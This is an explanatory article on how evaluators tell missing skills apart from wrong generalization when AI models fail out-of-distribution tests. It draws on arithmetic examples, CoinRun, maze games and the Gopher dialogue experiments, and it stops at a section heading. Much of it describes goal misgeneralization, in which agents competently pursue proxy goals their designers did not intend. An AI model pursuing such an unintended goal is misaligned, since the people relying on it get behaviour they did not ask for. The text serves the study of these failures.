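# Telling missing skills from wrong generalization when AI models fail out-of-distribution tests

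## Why might a model fail on cases unlike its training data?

Developers train a machine-learning model on many examples, such as photographs with labels or sums with answers, and adjust it until its outputs are mostly right. When they then use it on new cases, it sometimes fails, especially if those cases differ in kind from the training examples. The model may never have learned the skill that the task needs. It may have learned the skill but lost it in the new setting, or kept the skill but applied it to the wrong goal. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do, or whether it is safe to use, have to work out which of these happened, and they can rarely do so from a test score alone.

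### Familiar cases and new ones

The training distribution is the population that the training examples come from, including which kinds of case it contains and how common each kind is. Suppose a model has learned to add from sums of two-digit numbers. An evaluator could hold some of those sums back during training and test the model on them afterwards. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the common practice, in which developers split one pool of data at random so that the training and test cases come from the same distribution. The evaluator could instead ask for 478 + 256. That would be an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses cases that differ systematically from those in the training data. The change from one kind of case to the other is called a distribution shift.

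Real shifts are less tidy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets where the cases change roughly as they do in practice. For example, a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals is tested on slides from another, and an animal classifier is tested on photos from new camera traps. Sometimes the kinds of case stay the same and only their proportions change. On all ten datasets, models with standard training scored substantially lower on the shifted cases. However, Koh and colleagues chose these datasets partly because the scores dropped, and they list others, including driving scenes and Yelp reviews, where a shift caused no such drop.

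Scores can drop very steeply on cases unlike the training data. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five language models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. Scores ranged from 0 to 11% in five "esoteric" languages, which are deliberately awkward to use but can in principle express any program that Python can.

Sharma and Chopra could not check whether those languages really lie outside the training data, because they had no access to that data for the closed models. They relied instead on the number of public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, which has at least 340 times as many in Python as in any of these languages. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided the guesswork by training a small model from scratch on stories without typing errors and then adding the errors. With a model trained on much of the internet,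 nobody can be that certain what the data leaves out, so "unlike its training data" becomes a matter of degree.

### Four ways to get 478 + 256 wrong

The right answer is 734. Suppose the model answers 624, which is the result of adding each column and dropping every carry. A model that works this way also gets 38 + 25 wrong, answering 53 instead of 63, even though that sum is as familiar as any. The length of the numbers therefore doesn't cause the error. The model has a capability deficit, which means it lacks a skill the task needs, even in familiar conditions. A familiar test made mostly of sums that need no carrying, like 31 + 25, could have hidden the gap.

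A different model might add two-digit numbers correctly, including carries, but give wrong answers with no clear pattern when adding three-digit numbers. This is capability misgeneralization, in which a skill breaks down in a new setting. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent in a simulated 3D world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

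A broken skill can produce regular errors as well as scattered ones. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most of the errors were of two kinds. The model either shifted one number sideways against the other or slipped on a carry where a column came to exactly 9 or 10. These slips accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. A regular error therefore does not always mean that a model has learned a wrong rule.

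Now suppose the answer is 134. That is 78 + 56, so the model has added the last two digits of each number and ignored the rest. It added correctly but followed the wrong rule. On two-digit sums, "add the last two digits of each number" and "add the numbers" always give the same result, so nothing in training could favour one rule over the other. The wrong rule relies on a proxy, a feature or goal that coincides with the intended one in training but differs from it later.

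Geirhos and colleagues call such rules shortcuts. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons always in the other two. The network did well on new pictures of the same sort but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by corner. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures from the training distribution can't distinguish these rules. They also cite a more worrying case, a pneumonia detector for X-ray scans that had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there.

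Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on which settings the model's design and training method favor, and partly on chance, such as the random values that training starts from.

When the model is an agent, following a wrong rule can amount to pursuing a wrong goal. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues also paired their sphere-visiting agent with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the bot capably around every obstacle and was penalized repeatedly. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco,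 Koch and colleagues, 2022), in which an agent trained on the video game CoinRun often ran past the coin to the place where the coin had been during training.

Finally, the model may answer 73 because a limit on output length cut off the final 4. This is a test artefact, a failure caused by the wording, format or limits of the test rather than by the skill or goal that the evaluator meant to test. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this failure in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A length cap copied from an older set-up stops the model before it finishes, and the attempt scores zero. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 0 out of 200. For most of the tasks, the scoring program required a final line beginning with ANSWER, and the model did not reliably write one, even where spot-checks found that its reasoning had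 reached the right result.

### What the score leaves open

All four of these models score roughly zero on a test of three-digit sums that need carries. Testing them on a few more sums distinguishes them.

| Explanation | 38 + 25 (= 63) | 478 + 256 (= 734) | 521 + 364 (= 885) | 478 + 256, no length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability deficit (cannot carry) | 53 | 624 | 885 | 624 |
| Capability misgeneralization (skill breaks on longer numbers) | 63 | scattered | scattered | scattered |
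| Wrong rule (adds last two digits) | 63 | 134 | 85 | 134 |
| Test artefact (output stops after two characters) | 63 | 73 | 88 | 734 |

The familiar sum 38 + 25 separates the deficit from the other three explanations, since only the model that cannot carry gets it wrong. Rerunning the failed sum with a higher length limit separates the artefact from the others, since only that failure goes away. This rerun is a control condition, a version of the test that changes one suspected cause and holds the rest fixed. To tell the broken skill from the wrong rule, the evaluator needs more three-digit sums, to see whether a single rule predicts the answers in advance. For example, "add the last two digits" predicts 85 for 521 + 364. If the model answers 85 and its answers keep matching the rule on other sums, a broken skill becomes hard to believe.

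Evaluators need to choose the familiar sum with some care. A two-character output limit cuts the answer to 78 + 56 from 134 to 13, which they could easily mistake for trouble with carrying.

The programming problems are a real example of a score with several possible explanations. Sharma and Chopra took the low scores in esoteric languages as evidence of "a real capability ceiling". Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested models on four of the five languages again in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. This time the models worked as agents that could edit files, run their programs without limit and submit each solution up to three times. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, including all 80 in a language called Whitespace, where it had previously solved none. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%.

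So the first score did not show that the ability was missing. The second score is also a little hard to interpret. In Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character commands, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 of 80 problems solved to 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27.

Elicitation means getting a model to show a skill it already has, through prompting, tools or brief training. It is debatable whether an agent that works out a strange language by trial and error is showing an old skill or learning a new one. A related measure, target-tuned accuracy, is the model's accuracy on the new cases after brief training on examples of them. It is used to estimate what the model can do.

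When an agent fails, there are more possible causes to consider. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of command-line tasks, examines tasks on which every recorded attempt failed. The agent may lack the capability being tested, but the cause may also be missing context, the computing environment, the software that runs the agent, or the program that checks its work. The auditors left a case unresolved when the records did not identify the cause, which seems right.

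### One name, several meanings

Vladimir Mikulik distinguished failing skills from failing goals in 2019, before most of these experiments. His short note, *2-D Robustness*, proposed measuring robustness along two axes, capabilities and alignment, instead of one. Later writers have largely agreed on what goal misgeneralization is. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as competent behaviour towards an unintended goal on out-of-distribution inputs, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise requires the agent to be robustly capable in the new setting.

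Definitions of capability failure vary. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the term capability misgeneralization only when a model behaved well on its training distribution and then acts incompetently outside it. Shah and colleagues use "capability generalization failure" for any model that cannot pursue the intended goal in the test setting, whether or not it ever had the skill. In his 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Evan Hubinger calls an agent "capability robust" if it does well, even in new conditions, by the goal it appears to be pursuing, which may not be the one its developers intended.

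From here on, we use "generalization failure" in the narrow sense, to mean that a model shows a skill in familiar conditions but, in new ones, loses it or uses it under a wrong rule or goal. "Capability generalization failure" is then another name for capability misgeneralization. The model that answers 624 has a capability deficit but no generalization failure, though it could count as having one under Shah and colleagues' wording. "Wrong rule" describes the model that answers 134 well enough, since talk of goals fits agents better than calculators. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that skill and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled answers.

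### When the causes pile up

Each of the invented models has one fault, but a real model may have several. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a tiny language model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then tested it on three-digit addition. The training data covered every component skill (a simpler skill that the larger task requires), at least for single columns, because each pair of digits occurred both with and without an incoming carry.

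The model got 92% of sums right in the familiar two-digit layout, such as 49 + 07. When Shintani wrote the same sums in a three-digit layout, such as 049 + 007, the model got 0.08% right. Examples in both layouts raised its score on the rewritten sums to 44%, but its score on sums of actual three-digit numbers stayed at zero.

The next obstacle was that the model had apparently learned the wrong rule for the hundreds digit. In training, both numbers were below 100, so the hundreds digit of the answer was 1 if the tens column carried and 0 if it did not. The model could therefore get this digit right by tracking only whether a carry arrived. Extra examples aimed at this confusion reversed its preference for the wrong digit, while an equal number of repeated familiar sums, used as a control, did not.

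Even then the model mostly failed. It now got the top two digits right in 31 to 69% of cases, depending on the type of sum, but it also got both of the lower digits right in only 5 to 8% of those cases. Shintani interprets this to mean that the model could not attach the right ending to a correct beginning. This is close to a composition failure, in which a model has each component skill but fails at a task that combines them. The network is tiny and was trained only on sums, so a large model may not fail in the same order.

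## When does a model have a skill that it does not show?

A model that answers 53 to 38 + 25 has failed to carry the 1, but one wrong answer is not enough to conclude that it can't carry. It might do so if the question were worded differently, if the prompt included a solved sum, or if it could write out its working. An evaluator who reports a capability deficit is claiming that the skill is missing, and whether that is true depends on what it means for a model to have a skill.

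### Competence and performance

Babies and animals often know more than their behaviour suggests, so psychologists routinely distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced it in the 1960s to explain why fluent speakers sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of a long sentence. They know the grammar, but limited memory and attention interfere with their use of it. Firestone calls such obstacles performance constraints.

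Babies may drop their toys because they don't know that things fall, or just because their hands are clumsy. Researchers showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected them to fall. Removing a constraint can also confirm that a skill is missing. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the syntax.

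Firestone wants the same care in comparisons between people and machines, mostly image classifiers. Some classifiers confidently give certain patterns of visual noise seemingly absurd labels, such as "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list and can't answer "black and white bars on a swirly background". When Firestone and a colleague had people choose from the same kind of list, people agreed with the machines more often than chance.

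Another failure is much stronger evidence of a missing skill. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. The networks easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape encloses another. People need about six examples to learn one of the same-different problems, but the best network was no better than guessing after a million. People and networks chose between the same two labels, and the images were very simple. Firestone concludes that these networks really differ from people on this task, but allows that a more accommodating test might still reveal the ability.

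A verdict that a skill is missing gets stronger as plausible obstacles are ruled out, but it is never quite final, because someone can always suggest another. Even the answer key can be an obstacle. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time.

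### One ability, tested in two ways

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested how much auxiliary task demands matter for language models. These are challenges that come with a test but have nothing to do with the ability it is meant to measure. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds an auxiliary demand even if the arithmetic stays the same, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself more difficult.

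They took 13 openly available models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction. They tested each of four abilities in a more demanding way and a less demanding way:

| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities the model gives to a set of possible answers |
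| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask the model which word is likely to come next | Read off the probability the model gives the actual word |
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is more grammatical | Check which sentence the model finds more probable |

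In one of the puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and Hu and Frank tested whether this gap was wider for weaker models. It was significantly wider on digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but the trend was not statistically significant on the puzzles. The larger models strongly favored the tempting answer on the puzzles, so size didn't reliably help them. The Pythia family was also an exception, because its gap hardly changed with size on the digit patterns and the puzzles.

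Hu and Frank then tested a single model, OLMo 7B, on digit patterns and word prediction at ten stages of its training. The gap again narrowed as the model improved. On word prediction, its score when measured directly levelled off early at a high value, while its answers to the explicit question kept improving. An evaluator who only asked the question would have concluded that the model gained the ability later than it did.

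When a small model fails an OOD test that also has unfamiliar instructions, the failure is rather weak evidence of a deficit. But the easier test may not always be the right one, since picking the correct answer from a list may take less knowledge than producing it. Hu and Frank reply that both tests draw on the same probabilities inside the model, and that a correct answer can be more probable than the other options but still too improbable to appear when the model writes freely. They also acknowledge that the choice of options can distort the result, and cite work in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them from deliberately misleading options.

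Which demands count as auxiliary also depends on the ability the evaluator wants to measure. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that fails to find a reward hidden behind an obstacle. The agent may not understand that hidden things still exist, may have a poor memory, or may navigate badly. Someone studying memory would treat navigation as the auxiliary demand, while someone studying navigation would treat memory that way. Because a single failure can't separate these explanations, the paper proposes estimating several abilities together from the pattern of results over many tasks.

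### What "trying" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can reliably succeed under some set of conditions without having the skill, because success can be a coincidence. They think most practitioners assume, roughly, that such success is enough. For example, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding anything. In a real case, BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

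Harding and Sharadin's own definition adds a condition. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling answers, its output reliably succeeds when that output is best explained as directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying" for short, and they don't mean that the model has a will or intentions.

They propose a two-part test for it. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the request as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model that outputs 57 on request fails the first part. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to answer 57, but it fails the second part because its answer is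 likely to change with the wording.

To evaluate a model, they would run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail this test, and measure how often the rest are right. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under any of the conditions, it has the capability. By this standard, a refusal is poor evidence of inability. They argue that training a chatbot to be harmless mostly changes how often it tries to write hate speech, not how well it would do if it tried.

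The account also works well for the model that adds only the last two digits of each number and so answers 134 to 478 + 256. Changing 478 to 578 leaves its answer at 134, so it isn't trying to add the whole numbers. An evaluator who changed 478 to 479 would have missed this, because the model's answer would have risen by one, as it also would if the model were adding the whole numbers. Harding and Sharadin say that evaluators have to choose changes for which the rival explanations predict different results. The wrong answers then don't count as attempts to add the whole numbers, so they leave open whether the model could add three-digit numbers if it tried.

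The model that drops every carry is a harder case. Its answer of 624 changes with the digits but not with the wording, so it passes the test and seems to be trying to add and failing, which is the result one would want for a capability deficit. But "add each column and drop the carries" predicts its answers better than "add the numbers" does, so the best explanation of the output is that the model is doing a different task perfectly. By that reasoning, a model with regular enough errors would never count as failing at anything. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone cannot settle which explanation is best, and suggest that evaluators may have to look at the computation inside the model.

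They raise another difficulty themselves. Harmlessness training could be so thorough that no prompt would make the model attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. As a possible fix, they suggest considering only actions that are practically available to the model, as measured by how probable those actions are. That makes capability partly a matter of degree.

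### Skills that a little tuning brings out

Shah and colleagues needed a definition of capability because, in their account, goal misgeneralization occurs only when a model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing a different one. The definition therefore determines whether a failure counts as a wrong goal or a lack of capability.

Under one provisional definition, a model is capable of a task in a given setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there quickly, relative to the time it would take to learn the task from scratch. Tuning may mean rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning, which is further training on a small number of examples. The definition doesn't require any notion of the model trying. Because it is specific to a setting, a model can be capable of adding numbers in one layout but not in another.

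The idea comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, a model that writes computer programs. When the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could, and the gap increased with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. To justify saying that Codex could do better, Chen and colleagues listed sufficient conditions for a model to have a skill it does not show. Meeting one condition is enough to show capability, but failing them all does not disprove it. Shah and colleagues turned the tuning condition into a definition, which is a stronger claim.

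One obvious complaint is that "quickly" has no threshold. Ten examples are surely few and ten million surely many, but the definition doesn't settle the cases in between. Harding and Sharadin suggest using the amount of computing that the tuning requires as a measure of how hard the skill is to bring out. An evaluator could then report that amount and leave readers to judge it. I expect this to help more with comparing models than with classifying a model somewhere in the middle, for which people still want a yes or no.

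The more serious objection is that tuning may teach the skill. A Spanish speaker who knows no Italian can still learn it much faster than someone who speaks no Romance language. In the same way, a model with related skills might pick up a new one from a few examples. Chen and colleagues try to exclude this by allowing only techniques that use capabilities "latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities", but an evaluator can't apply that rule without already knowing which capabilities are latent. The comparison with learning from scratch avoids this circularity, but it counts the Spanish speaker as capable of Italian.

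Harding and Sharadin treat the tuned model as a different model from the original, since tuning and ordinary training differ only in degree. They count success after a little tuning as indirect evidence that the original had the skill. That seems the safer reading, and it also applies to target-tuned accuracy, a model's accuracy after brief training on the new cases.

Chen and colleagues also describe a way to show that a model has a skill without tuning the model on that skill. If the model can do a larger task that the evaluator knows requires the skill, then it has the skill. For example, a model that reliably does long multiplication by the school method must be able to carry, but it is hard to know that the model uses that method.

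### A skill that needs a worked example

Suppose a model gets 478 + 256 wrong when the question stands alone, but right when the prompt first shows that 312 + 459 = 771. On both accounts, the model could probably add all along. One example is very little tuning compared with learning addition from scratch. Harding and Sharadin would also say that solved examples help a model to "try" the intended task instead of some other one.

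This is convincing because a single solved sum, with no working, could hardly teach a model to carry. If the prompt explained carrying column by column, the model might simply be following those instructions. The evaluator would then have shown only that the model can add when someone explains how, which is a smaller claim. Control conditions that vary how much the example reveals can help distinguish a skill the model already had from one the prompt supplied.

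*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, defines capability in terms of such conditions. It scores a model on each task three times: with no help, with the correct results of the earlier steps, and with false results. For addition, an evaluator might tell the model which columns produce a carry. If its score then jumped, the model's problem would be working out the carries, not using them.

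The purpose of the evaluation also matters. Harding and Sharadin separate a general ability from the ability to do something in the setting where the model is used. If a model can add only when given a worked example, and customers will never include one, then for them the model can't add. They also suggest that when a model's tools become elaborate enough, the combination should be treated as a new model. This helps explain why GPT-5.4 scored so differently in the esoteric programming languages with and without the chance to run its programs, since the two scores belong to different systems.

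### A skill that appears one time in fifty

Suppose a model gets a sum right in 2% of its attempts. Two recent papers on reasoning models would classify this sum in opposite ways. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as effectively impossible for a model if its chance of success is below about 2.3%. This figure comes from the statistical rule of thumb that after 128 attempts without a success, the true rate is probably no higher than 3 in 128. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sets the threshold between 0.1% and 1%, so the sum would count as one the model can solve.

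The second work distinguishes accuracy, the chance of being right in one attempt, from capability, the chance of being right at least once in several attempts. If a model succeeds in one attempt with probability p, it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.02, this probability is 64% for 50 attempts and 92% for 128. So a model on the "impossible" side of the first threshold would usually succeed at least once in the number of attempts used to set that threshold.

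Neither threshold is right for every purpose. Random guessing would succeed about once in fifty tries on a question with fifty possible answers, but only about once in 900 tries when the answer is a three-digit number such as 734. Fifty attempts may be enough for a user if a program can check the answers, as it often can with code, but without a checker the user can't tell which of the fifty answers to believe.

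The other 49 attempts also matter. If the model refuses or answers some other question, Harding and Sharadin would discard those outputs. Its record on real attempts might then be perfect, but they would be wary of relying on so few attempts. If all 49 are real attempts at the sum, the model does not succeed reliably and so lacks the capability under those conditions. Harding and Sharadin make an exception for harmful capabilities such as producing hate speech, where even one situation in which the model does it may be concerning.

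An average score can hide the difference between lacking a skill and using it unreliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this difference with a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. At first, the model solves nine tasks every time and never solves the tenth. If it later solves six every time and never solves the other four, it has lost capability. If it still solves nine at least once, but none on all four attempts, it has lost reliability. Both changes can produce the same average. Solving six tasks every time gives 24 successes out of 40 attempts, and so does solving six tasks three times and three tasks twice.

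*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) treats abilities as matters of degree, with separate measures for consistency over repeated trials, performance under disturbance, and success in new conditions. A model can be consistent over repeated trials but do badly in new conditions, which is the pattern an OOD test is designed to expose.

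## How can a model keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal?

An agent that scores badly in new conditions may still be using every skill it showed in familiar ones. This is fairly easy to see in video games, because an observer can judge how well an agent runs and jumps separately from where it goes. The first experiments to separate skill from goal used small game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely.

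### Two counts in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues altered the game so that the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels of this version, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still crossed these levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

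They then trained a series of agents and counted two kinds of failure. On the training levels, they counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck and so reached neither the coin nor the end. On levels with a randomly placed coin, they counted cases of goal misgeneralization, in which the agent missed the coin but still reached the end.

A missed coin is counted only if the agent reaches the end of the level, which takes skill. An agent that dies on one of the new levels before getting to the coin appears in neither count. The two counts can show that many failures were competent, but not how often the agent's skill broke down on the new levels.

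A coin in the middle of a level often lies in the agent's path, so even an agent that ignores coins will pick some up. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would miss the coin by measuring how often agents ran into an invisible one. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed coins in the middle less often than this baseline predicts, so the coins seem to have attracted them somewhat.

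Two other teams found even less evidence that their agents were pursuing the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost exactly the same reward as before. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared their trained agent with a crude policy that moved or jumped to the right at random. The crude policy got the coin in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent in 59.13%. The team thought the trained agent might have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava.

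The failure was easy to prevent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to train agents that collected coins anywhere.

Two per cent is not a general threshold, though. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small maze games in which a mouse could learn a proxy goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually was. They varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal required different behavior. With standard training, the mouse kept following the proxy until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. They also scored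 each agent on the proxy goal in levels of this kind. A high score there is direct evidence that the agent kept its skill after the change, and the two CoinRun counts provide only part of that evidence.

They have a simple explanation for why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 on each level, and a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible on the other levels, so its average is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops within some distance ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with the agent that pursues the proxy.

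*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a related result. When different goals call for exactly the same behaviour throughout training, even an agent that is optimal on every training case may have the wrong goal. Both results show only that this can happen, not how often.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a maze game. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

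In another version, neither object had a fixed place. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Its training was equally consistent with seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

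The evidence that the agent prefers colour is weaker than it first appeared. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the line in about half of them and the gem in about 20%, so in many of the original trials the agent may have seen only one of the two objects.

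They rebuilt the game so that both objects stayed visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. This is probably because computer images store yellow as a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line by its green component would go to the green line, while one that used the red component would go to the gem. Most agents remained competent throughout, so retraining with a different seed could change the apparent goal without changing the skill. "It prefers colour to shape" was therefore a reasonable summary of the first result but didn't reliably predict what another agent would do.

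In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

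### Testing for goal-directed behaviour

To call any of this "pursuing the wrong goal", one needs a way of telling pursuit from mere motion. Langosco and colleagues adapted a method that compares two explanations of an agent's path through the test environment. One explanation is that the path comes from an "agent", which here means a policy that tends to earn some reward R. The other is that it comes from a "device", a rule for turning observations into actions that nobody has optimized for anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the candidate rewards or devices and weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

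p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | reward R) × prior(R)

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | device d) × prior(d)

By this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device, averaged over the paths the policy takes. The same calculation ranks the candidate rewards by how well they explain the behaviour, which gives an estimate of what the agent is pursuing.

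They checked the definition on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The middle columns of the table give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
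| Random steps, unless they meet one memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method sorted all four correctly, but the test was easy. The researchers generated the paths by rule, not with a trained network. The devices could sense only the kind of square in front of them, so they could not easily imitate a purposeful route. A real agent with a broken skill may also move less randomly than the one in the table. If an agent headed straight into a corner and stayed there, the method might well classify it as pursuing the corner, since every accessible square was on the list of possible goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments and that sensible priors over goals are generally hard to choose.

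### One agent, two changes

The sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues studied failed in both ways. It got stuck when its view was upside down, but it competently followed a misleading partner into repeated penalties. When it followed that partner, it scored much worse than an agent that does nothing or moves at random, which usually scores 0 or 1 in this game. The agent also received its past rewards as an input, so it had information that something was wrong.

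Shah and colleagues chose examples that met three criteria. The model behaves well in training but badly in the new setting, without further tuning. It clearly keeps some of its capabilities. It also performs some non-trivial task almost perfectly in the new setting, and that task can be treated as its apparent goal. "Follow the partner" is such a task, but "stay near the top of the map" hardly counts. A model can meet all three criteria without representing a goal or wanting anything.

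Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, a requirement that Langosco and colleagues' definition lacks. For example, a CoinRun level might place the coin behind a new kind of barrier that the agent can't pass, and the agent might run to the end by another route. The reward is low and the behaviour is goal-directed, so Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, since the agent couldn't have got the coin.

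It is less clear that the sphere-visiting agent meets this requirement. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent. To cope with a misleading partner, it would also have to work out the right order from the penalties. It may be able to do that after a little tuning, but good navigation isn't evidence that it can.

The requirement is easier to check in their language model example. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer requested both values before answering. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" Given the value 6, it produced the right answer, 8.

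The instructions told Gopher to give the value once it knew all the variables, so it had no need to ask what 6 was. In all ten examples, however, "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question before answering" had led to the same behaviour. Gopher answered correctly after asking, which shows that it could do the sum. It did make arithmetic mistakes, such as working out 6 + u as −4 when u was −4 in another dialogue, but mistakes like that don't explain the unnecessary question.

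A learned goal can also be only partly wrong. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. One agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, but it also collected some apples. Its behaviour fell somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

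### Did the agent recognize the coin?

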